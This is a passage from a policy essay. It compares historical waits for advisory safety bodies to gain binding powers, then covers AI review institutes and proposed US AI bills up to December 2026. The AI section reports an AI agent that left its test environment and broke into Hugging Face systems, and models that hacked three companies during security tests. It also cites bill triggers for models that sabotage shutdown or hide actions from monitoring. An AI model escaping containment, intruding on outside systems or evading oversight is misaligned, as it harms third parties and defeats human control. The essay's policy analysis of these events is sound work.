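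Binding power would also make an investigator accountable for the cost of what it required. An advisory board can recommend the safest system it knows and let someone else decide whether it is worth the price. Positive train control cost railways about $15 billion, according to Railway Age (2020). If it prevents as many deaths in its first 50 years as the board counted in the previous 50, the installation cost would be about $50 million per life saved. That estimate leaves out injuries, damage and running costs, but a regulator might hesitate to require a system at that price.

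An obvious objection to keeping review bodies advisory is that people die while someone else decides whether to act on the advice. Some of the 154 train accidents would have happened anyway because the technology was not ready, but the NTSB asked for speed control in 1971 and Congress did not require train control until 2008. Separating the investigator from the regulator works well only if the regulator acts on good advice or gives a convincing reason for refusing it. The FAA's unacceptable replies to 60 open recommendations suggest that a duty to reply guarantees neither.

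These arguments also apply much better to a body that investigates accidents than to one that reviews an activity before it starts. A railway inspector examining a new line in 1842 needed it to stay closed until the company had finished it, and that did not depend on anyone admitting fault.

### What the unfinished waits do to the average

Six of the waits in the earlier sections ended in binding powers: 49 years for equipment on British railways, 42 for American coal mines, 33 for the FDIC, about eight for British medicines, seven for European banks and six and a half for British fertility treatment. The average wait was just over 24 years and the median about 21.

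That average leaves out four bodies that never gained binding powers. The reactor safeguards committee has been advisory for 79 years, the NTSB for 59 and the Chemical Safety Board for about 36. The gene research committee had been advisory for about 45 years when it lost its reviewing role. Including these four raises the average to at least 36 years. The median, calculated with the survivor function described earlier, doubles to 42 years.

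The larger figures are not necessarily better, because the NTSB's 59 years are not a delay if Congress, which chose to make the board an independent adviser, never intends to make it a regulator. Britain's medicines committee, by contrast, began work after the government had promised a law. The 24-year average is too optimistic for a new advisory body whose government has made no such promise, because that body may never gain binding powers.

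## What makes the wait long, and what can shorten it

The waits in these histories range from two to eighty years, and four bodies never gained binding powers. In the table, a plus sign marks a wait that has not ended, and "None" marks a power that lawmakers granted without citing a disaster. The one new row concerns a 1938 American law that let the government keep unsafe new drugs off the market.

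| Body or power | Review began | Prompting harm | Law | In force | First recorded use | Founding-to-power | Harm-to-law | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways: keeping new lines closed | Aug 1840 | None | Jul 1842 | Jul 1842 | By Jul 1858 | 2 years | n/a | Promotion |
| British railways: equipment on open lines | Aug 1840 | Armagh, Jun 1889 | Aug 1889 | Aug 1889 | Not identified | 49 years | 79 days | Promotion |
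| American drugs: blocking new products | 1906 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Jun 1938 | Jun 1938 | Not identified | 32 years | Under a year | Promotion |
| American coal mines: stop orders | Jul 1910 | Orient No. 2, Dec 1951 | Jul 1952 | 1952 | Not identified | 42 years | 208 days | Promotion |
| American coal mines: mandatory fines | Jul 1910 | Farmington, Nov 1968 | Dec 1969 | By 1970 | 1970 | About 60 years | 405 days | Promotion |
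| American coal mines: pattern of violations | Jul 1910 | Scotia, Mar 1976 | Nov 1977 | Oct 1990, with its rules | Apr 2011 | 80 years | 20 months | Replacement |
| American banks (FDIC): cease-and-desist orders | 1933 | None | Oct 1966 | Oct 1966 | 1971 | 33 years | n/a | Promotion |
| American reactors: refusing a licence | Jun 1947 | None | 1954 | 1954 | Not identified | 7 years | n/a | Power went to the agency advised |
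| British medicines: licensing | Jun 1963 | Thalidomide, Dec 1961 | Oct 1968 | Sep 1971 | Not identified | 8 years | 6 years 11 months | Replacement |
| Japanese reactors: a new authority | Oct 1978 | Fukushima, Mar 2011 | Jun 2012 | Sep 2012 | By May 2013 | 34 years | 467 days | Replacement |
| British fertility clinics: licensing | Mar 1985 | None | Nov 1990 | Aug 1991 | Not identified | 6½ years | n/a | Replacement |
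| European banks: binding decisions | Jan 2004 | Lehman Brothers, Sep 2008 | Nov 2010 | Jan 2011 | Not identified | 7 years | 800 days | Replacement |
| American reactor safeguards committee | Jun 1947 | – | – | – | – | 79+ years | – | Still advisory |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 1967 | – | – | – | – | 59+ years | – | Still advisory |
| American gene research committee | 1974 | – | – | – | – | None in 45 years | – | Lost its reviewing role in 2019 |
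| Chemical Safety Board | 1990 | – | – | – | – | 36+ years | – | Still advisory |

These cases were included because they have usable dates. They are not a random sample, so their average is not a reliable guide to the next wait. Two of the waits, measured from a body's founding to its gaining binding powers, also overstate how exposed the public was, because Japanese ministries could refuse reactor licences long before 2012 and American officials could seize mislabelled drugs before 1938. Three of the five waits under ten years ended when the advisory body was replaced, but two of those three bodies, the British medicines and fertility committees, were meant to be temporary from the start.

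### Attention after a disaster

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed its definition so that researchers could measure such events. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland's definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare. It must also harm or threaten an identifiable place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field.

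A new topic of debate does not always lead to a new law. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but rarely change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also report that a single disaster seldom makes reform possible. More often, reform becomes possible when another event follows repeated experience of the same problem, and only for as long as the public and the press are paying attention.

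Attention explains the timing of many laws in the table. A harm prompted the law in eight of the twelve completed waits, and in six of those the law came within two years of the harm. These gaps look short partly because lawmakers tend to cite the most recent disaster. Attention explains much less well why decades of accidents came first, and four powers came without any disaster.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event helps explain which dangers lawmakers ignored. Railway workers crushed between wagons, and most of the miners killed underground, died one or two at a time, so their deaths did not meet the definition.

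Slow harms have a similar disadvantage. DeLeo and colleagues tracked mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, but they concluded that it did not meet the definition of a focusing event. It was not sudden, a surprise to experts, or confined to one place. When they wrote, in the pandemic's second year, it had not yet produced lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards.

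### A proposal ready for the opening

In Kingdon's wider theory, a disaster is only one of the things a reform needs. He described three streams of activity: problems competing for attention, worked-out solutions, and politics, which includes the party balance and the national mood. Reform becomes possible when its supporters join all three. A mine explosion provides the problem, but supporters still need a bill and the votes to pass it.

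The harm-to-law intervals broadly fit this theory. Lawmakers already had proposals to work from when the Armagh and Orient No. 2 disasters happened, and when Americans learned about thalidomide. The resulting laws took 79, 208 and 312 days respectively. The plan for a European banking authority came five months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and that law took 800 days. Britain had no medicines bill until six years after thalidomide left the market, and its law took 2,519 days.

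Five cases cannot prove that drafting a bill in advance shortened the wait, because the cases also differed in other ways. Europe's law needed agreement among many governments, while Congress in 1962 was only extending the powers of an existing regulator. A ready bill is also a sign that influential people already want the reform, and their determination may matter more than the text.

### The American drug law of 1938

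The 1938 law is a good test because its supporters had a bill four years before the disaster. Under the previous law, passed in 1906, government chemists checked food and drugs already on sale, but no company had to test a new drug for safety before selling it. Harvey Wiley, the chemist behind the 1906 law, had expected his staff simply to explain violations to the offenders, who would then correct them (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*).

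Cavers, who helped draft the replacement bill, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand. The Senate passed a version in May 1935 and the House passed another in June 1936. The bill died the next day, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) police even health-related advertising. The Senate passed it again in March 1937, but the House took no action that year.

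In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company's pharmacist had checked only how the product looked, tasted and smelled. Cavers put the deaths at between 73 and just over 90, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) gives 105. Officials recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but their only legal ground was that the company had called the product an "elixir", a term reserved for solutions in alcohol.

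The simplest account is that the deaths produced the law, and *Elixirs, diluents* describes the law as a reaction to them. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 act to examine this "tragedy" account, in which a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond with regulation. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves.

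Cavers's history suggests that the disaster only partly explains the new law. He thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, but the disaster was directly responsible for its most important drug provision. The 1933 drafters had left out any general licensing system, which Cavers considered politically impossible. He thought the poisonous elixir might well have gone on sale even if Congress had already enacted any of the earlier versions of the bill.

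After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to bar new drugs from interstate trade unless experts generally recognised them as safe or the government had found them "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938. The House put a similar provision into the main bill, and President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June.

The prepared bill therefore allowed the new power to become law quickly, and the deaths gave Congress a reason to grant it. It is less clear whether the House would have passed the main bill in 1938 without the deaths. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, credits the public outcry with getting it passed. Cavers shows that opposition continued despite the outcry, with apple growers still fighting that spring to make pesticide limits easier to challenge in court.

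### Organised opposition

Cavers also explains why a bill that was likely to pass took five years. Almost every congressional district had a food, drug or cosmetics business, while consumers were hard to organise. Newspapers depended on those businesses for advertising. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

Another government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, was also among the opponents. It already policed advertising and lobbied hard to keep the job. It also opposed an attempt by some House members to let it seek fines for false advertisements. People who want to give an agency stronger powers cannot assume that the agency will want them.

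According to Cavers, most companies wanted a law weak enough not to interfere with their business but strong enough to satisfy the public. They did not try to defeat the bill outright, because that would suggest they could not withstand regulation. Opposition seems to have weakened laws in other fields too. Parliament acted quickly after Armagh but dropped the clause on wagon couplings, and Congress acted quickly after Orient No. 2 but exempted small mines.

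Waits have been shorter where the people under review needed a law themselves. American companies could not own reactors until Congress created a licensing system, and British embryo researchers wanted licensing because the alternative might have been a ban. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some compulsory certification, because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. But an industry that wants a regulator may not want a strict one, and aviation standards rose significantly only after later accidents, such as a crash at the Grand Canyon in 1956.

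### Knowledge and leverage

The British scholar David Collingridge offered a different explanation in 1980. When a technology is new, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but once the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that later writers often cite it without engaging with the rest of his work.

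The longest waits in the table came from inspectors' lack of leverage over companies that had already built their railways or opened their mines, not from a lack of knowledge. Railway and mine inspectors knew the main remedies decades before they could order them. The Board of Trade gained power over new lines 47 years before it could order equipment on existing ones. Lack of knowledge did more to weaken the advice itself than to prolong the wait, as in Japan's 1990 guide on power failures at reactors.

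*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and finds it real but less disabling than it sounds. Supporters of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, but as the activity grows, the harm becomes harder to deny and engineers show that controls are affordable. A new technology is also manageable if it causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new type of factory emits a known pollutant. The harder cases involve newly discovered kinds of harm, such as damage to the ozone layer, or loosely defined technologies, which the article says include artificial intelligence.

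The article adds that letting regulation fall behind and then catch up is a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) argues that AI may not meet this condition. Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if the necessary hardware spreads, if algorithms keep improving, or if somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model, and they might pass the point of no return without recognising it. None of the older cases can confirm this forecast. British railway companies, for example, could still fit better brakes when the order finally came in 1889.

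### Getting the law ready

A bill drafted in advance shortens the time between a harm and the law that follows it. Officials can prepare one at little cost, and the figures above suggest that it may save a year or more after a disaster. It does not shorten the wait before the disaster. Joseph Chamberlain's railway bill of 1884, for example, came five years before the Armagh rail disaster. A draft may also address the wrong danger, as the American drug bill did until 1937, so officials need to revise it as they learn more.

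Standby powers go further because lawmakers enact them in advance, though officials can use them only after a stated condition occurs. In principle this reduces the harm-to-law interval to nothing, and if the condition is a warning sign, officials can act before any harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a voluntary version among AI developers, called "if-then commitments". A company specifies a dangerous capability and the safety measures it will take if a model reaches that capability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. But a company can abandon these commitments because they don't bind it as a statutory standby power would.

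The length of the wait depends on the condition that triggers the power. The capital thresholds for American banks often take effect too late, and Silicon Valley Bank failed without reaching them. A political condition, like the declared emergency that the European Banking Authority has to wait for, can be worse, because governments may be reluctant to meet it. A better trigger would be one that inspectors can measure early and the company cannot easily manipulate. *Capability-Based Planning* treats the state's capacity to respond as the bottleneck in a crisis, so a standby power needs trained staff and access to information before anyone triggers it.

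Once a regulator has binding powers, temporary orders let it act sooner when it finds a danger. They spare American bank supervisors months of drafting and negotiation, yet the FDIC seldom used them. A bank can quickly challenge a temporary order in court, which may discourage supervisors from issuing one before their evidence is complete.

### Making advice count in the meantime

Requiring advice to be published and answered does not shorten the wait for binding powers, but it can make the wait less harmful. These requirements worked well for the American reactor committee, whose public letters concerned companies that needed a licence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no such leverage, has had less success with federal regulators.

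*When Things Go Wrong*, a report on inquests and public inquiries by the British law reform group JUSTICE, proposes a stronger duty for those who receive their recommendations. A national body would monitor what recipients did. If a recipient had not acted within a set time, the body could issue a notice of non-compliance and require an action plan. It could also brief new ministers on unfinished work, since ministers change jobs often. JUSTICE does not expect the body to seek court injunctions, so a recipient could still write a plan and do little to carry it out.

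Conditions on funding can take effect much sooner than a statute, as they did in American gene research. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how moratoria also paused early gene-splicing experiments and, decades later, work on making dangerous flu viruses spread more easily. It argues that such decisions influence private laboratories too, because researchers in these fields know one another and public agencies set the norms. But a laboratory that does not need the funding can legally carry on.

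Insurance can work similarly, but withdrawing it was too severe a sanction for the FDIC to use often. Conditions work better if the sponsor or insurer can reduce its support in steps. Governments could also attach safety conditions to their purchases, though none of the bodies in the table relied on this.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

The effect of a regulator's deadline depends on what happens if the regulator misses it. The drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency may let a dangerous product through by falling behind. Treating it as a refusal is safer for the public, but a slow agency can then deny patients a useful drug without explaining why.

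Even a deadline without automatic approval can pressure reviewers. In 1992, Congress passed a law charging drug companies fees to help fund reviews of their products, to get useful medicines approved promptly. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Daniel Carpenter, who studies the FDA's history, traces flaws in American drug review to this law rather than to greedy companies or incompetent officials.

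A deadline can also force a reluctant regulator to act. Under the American rules on prompt corrective action, a supervisor needs the FDIC's agreement to leave a failing bank with its owners beyond the deadline, which makes it harder for officials to postpone a closure quietly.

An expiry date may shorten the wait for a law by making the law easier for doubters to accept. This may have happened in 1966, when Congress gave bank supervisors powers for a trial period without a disaster to prompt it. But a trial can end before anyone learns much. The FDIC issued its first cease-and-desist order so late that Congress had at most eighteen months of the agency's orders to judge. A lapse can also remove protection altogether, as it did with the federal coal mine standards of 1947. An expiry date is safer if the legislature must review the power well beforehand and the power continues until the legislature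 votes.

### Where the years go after the law

The American power over mines with a pattern of violations shows how little a faster statute can achieve by itself. The table compares the power's actual history after the Scotia explosion with two hypothetical histories. In the first, Congress legislates in 79 days, as Parliament did after Armagh. In the second, Congress takes as long as it actually did, but the agency writes its rules in two years and uses them within another year.

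| Stage | Actual | Faster law | Faster rules and first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster to law | 20 months | 3 months | 20 months |
| Law to rules in force | 155 months | 155 months | 24 months |
| Rules to first use | 246 months | 246 months | 12 months |
| Total | 421 months | 404 months | 56 months |

The faster law saves 17 of the 421 months (4%), while the faster agency saves 365 (87%). This is an extreme case, and it assumes that the speed of one stage does not affect the others. A hurried law might take even longer to turn into rules if Congress left the difficult questions to the agency, as it did here by not defining a pattern.

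Rule-making can take years even when an agency needs no new law and has a clear reason to act. A fire badly damaged the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority to write new safety rules, and it started a research programme on fires. It issued the rules in 1980, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which recommends similar authority for an AI regulator. Five years may be reasonable for reactors that run for decades, but rules for a technology that changes within months could be out of date by the time an agency issues them.

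Lawmakers can shorten these later stages by writing a usable definition into the act, setting a date for the rules, or letting the agency act on interim rules while it prepares permanent ones. The British railway law of 1889 set out the conditions a brake had to meet and took effect on the day it passed, but this was possible because inspectors had spent years working out what to ask for.

### The case against haste

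A law passed soon after a disaster may address the wrong problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that little about the attacks justified the move, since the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably good. The new emphasis on terrorism then weakened preparations for natural disasters. He blames the reorganisation for only some of what went wrong when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, because the agency had begun to decline before the attacks and the storm might have overwhelmed even a better one.

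Quick responses can also add up to a complicated system that still leaves gaps. The economist Sidney Webb complained early in the twentieth century that each British safety statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". Sirrs's *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* reports that by the early 1970s this approach had produced five main acts and almost five hundred sets of detailed regulations, yet about eight million workers had no statutory protection. Many inspectors doubted that more rules would help, and one chief inspector remarked that passing a law does not stop a man from dropping something on another man's head.

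This problem is worse when a technology is loosely defined. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists easily got around as their methods advanced. A law that defines dangerous AI by the features of today's models could fail in the same way.

Early rules may also protect established companies. A large company can afford tests and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and it may help write the standard. Cavers reports that leading food and drug advertisers came to favour FDA control of the "black sheep" in their industries. But he did not think this was the main motive for the 1938 law, because most companies feared the new burdens more than they hoped to gain from them. Exempting small companies has its own risk, since many of the small mines that Congress exempted in 1952 were hazardous.

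A weak early law can also do harm by convincing the public that the government has dealt with the problem. According to Cavers, the drug bill's opponents hoped for this effect. A power that officials never use can give the same false reassurance, although some unused powers do deter.

Opponents of haste can add that other laws may still cover an activity that has no statute of its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that courts apply existing criminal, contract and injury law to new technologies. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and the same report warns that the opportunity to set up good AI governance may not last.

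Most of these objections apply more strongly to detailed rules than to a power to stop or delay. The Board of Trade could keep a new railway line closed, and Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide, without a law that listed every danger in advance. An inspector with wide discretion can be arbitrary or too cautious, but a right of appeal and a duty to give reasons reduce that risk.

Collingridge also favoured decisions that people could correct later. Genus and Stirling explain that he recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Barnett likewise recommends steps that impose a relatively small burden now and preserve governments' ability to restrain AI later. Legislators can repeal a premature reporting duty or let it expire, but they may be unable to withdraw a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it.

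## AI review bodies, 2023 to December 2026

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI models. About three years later, in December 2026, neither institute could make a company hand over a model or stop a company from releasing one. Members of Congress had introduced three main bills to create such powers, all after AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems during testing. None had passed, and none would give the American institute the power to stop a model's release.

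### Access by agreement

The British and American bodies each began as an "AI Safety Institute" and changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. FedScoop dates the American body to late 2024, which would make its wait for binding powers two years so far instead of three.

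CAISI's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen to it, according to Transformer. Both institutes have less power in one respect than American mine inspectors had after 1941, because the inspectors could enter a mine without the owner's consent.

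The British institute has more influence than CAISI, although their legal positions are similar. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a loan. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure, since a government tester may report some findings privately. The British institute is also better connected. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and it works with the national cyber security agency.

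No law establishes CAISI either. The *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a U.S. House bill dated 18 June 2026, would establish an AI centre by law. According to Transformer, it would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. An earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million a year. The centre would be harder to abolish, but companies could still ignore it.

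### How the American centre lost ground

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Unlike the American reactor committee, CAISI had no act of Congress to protect its right to publish.

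On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision to impose the controls, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

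The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, therefore already had a binding power that could take a model away from its users for 19 days. But that power comes from export law, which governs who may receive a technology, so it is as blunt a tool for safety decisions as the FDIC's power to end a bank's insurance.

### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had rejected an earlier version in late May after industry objections, and said he did not want to hinder American competitiveness, according to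 EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Under a clause in the text published by the Federal Register, the order does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot use the order as its authority for a licensing system. Congress can still create one, and the Commerce Department still used export law later that month.

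Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, called it a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

By late July the White House had sent a draft of the framework to the AI companies for comment. The public still had not seen it on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the President to release it. Until it is public, outsiders cannot check whether a company has done what it agreed to.

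### The incidents of July 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a long series of actions by itself. During an OpenAI test in July 2026, an agent left its isolated test environment and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates.

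These intrusions into computer systems were far less serious than a mine explosion or a train collision. They matter to the design of a review body because they happened during testing, and a reviewer who sees a model only when it is ready for release would have been too late to prevent them.

### What the three bills would make binding

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The breach gave their sponsors an argument for the bills, but both proposals predate the disclosure. The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before the disclosure, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June. Gottheimer announced a third bill, the American AI Security Act,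 on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 23 July | 23 July | 10 November |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules |
| Condition | A serious incident has occurred | A catastrophe is imminent | A company plans to release or substantially change a model |
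| Time limit | None stated | 45 days, or 90 days after a full finding | 30 days, with one extension of 30 |
| Main House committee | Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce | Energy and Commerce; Intelligence |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to companies that offer others a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut the model down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and a request left unanswered after five days would count as refused. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

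Officials could use this standby power after a qualifying incident, even if no one had died. Qualifying incidents include those that cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and those in which a model sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitoring.

An event can trigger the bill's new power only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a model to find its flaws. The sponsors cited the OpenAI breach when they announced the bill, but Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second doubt, because the breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model and the bill concerns systems offered to others.

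A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court would probably have to decide. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies might test less if they had to report every failure that a test was designed to provoke. Congress could keep that benefit by ending the exclusion once a model affects systems outside the test.

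The FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on bigger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its risks and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would have to publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for an annual audit.
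- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed outside verifier, with access to its records at any time.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An emergency order would last 45 days if based on a preliminary finding and 90 days if based on a full one. The Secretary could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

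Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a model still being tested. But the threshold is very high. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach as a loss of control, but the breach alone would not have justified a suspension. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes outside verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

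The act would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer adapt other laws to this purpose, even if the new power proved too narrow.

Of the three, only the American AI Security Act would require government review of every covered model before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, access to the model and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government did not finish its review on time, the developer could release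 the model anyway.

The NSA's advice would therefore bind companies only if it arrived within 30 days, or 60 with the extension. The American drug law of 1938 likewise took away an agency's say if it fell behind. The NSA could miss its deadline if several developers submitted models in the same month. The review would also come too late to prevent an accident like those in July, because it starts when a company is preparing to release a model.

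Under all three bills, CAISI would remain at most an adviser. The FRONTIER Act would give powers to CAISI's parent department, much as the Atomic Energy Commission gained the power to license reactors while its safety committee stayed advisory.

### Where the bills stood in December

The quickest agreement after the July incidents came on 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, when Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Parliament took almost the same time to pass its railway law after Armagh, but that law let the Board of Trade give orders.

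When the Associated Press surveyed the proposals on 4 December, Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though its author, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January. The American AI Security Act had not left its two committees. Bills lapse if they do not pass by the end of a Congress, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

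The FRONTIER Act had more support but faced a more complicated dispute. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

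This argument is about which government should set the rules, and it could delay a federal stop order that both authors already support.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Lieu will join the House leadership. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed federal safety standards and continuous testing. Her outline leaves enforcement for later negotiation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

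### Powers enacted before the incidents

The European Union passed its AI Act without waiting for an incident of this kind. The Act, signed on 13 June 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

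The law came 25 months before the incident, but the Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI acknowledged the breach. Earlier enforcement might not have helped, since the act mainly concerns models on the European market and it is less certain whether it covers an internal prototype.

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on developers of the most advanced models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* warned in June 2026 that Congress might displace three state laws of this type. The state laws' main duties resemble those in the June federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers must publish reports on new models and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which covers matters such as model security and decisions about internal use.

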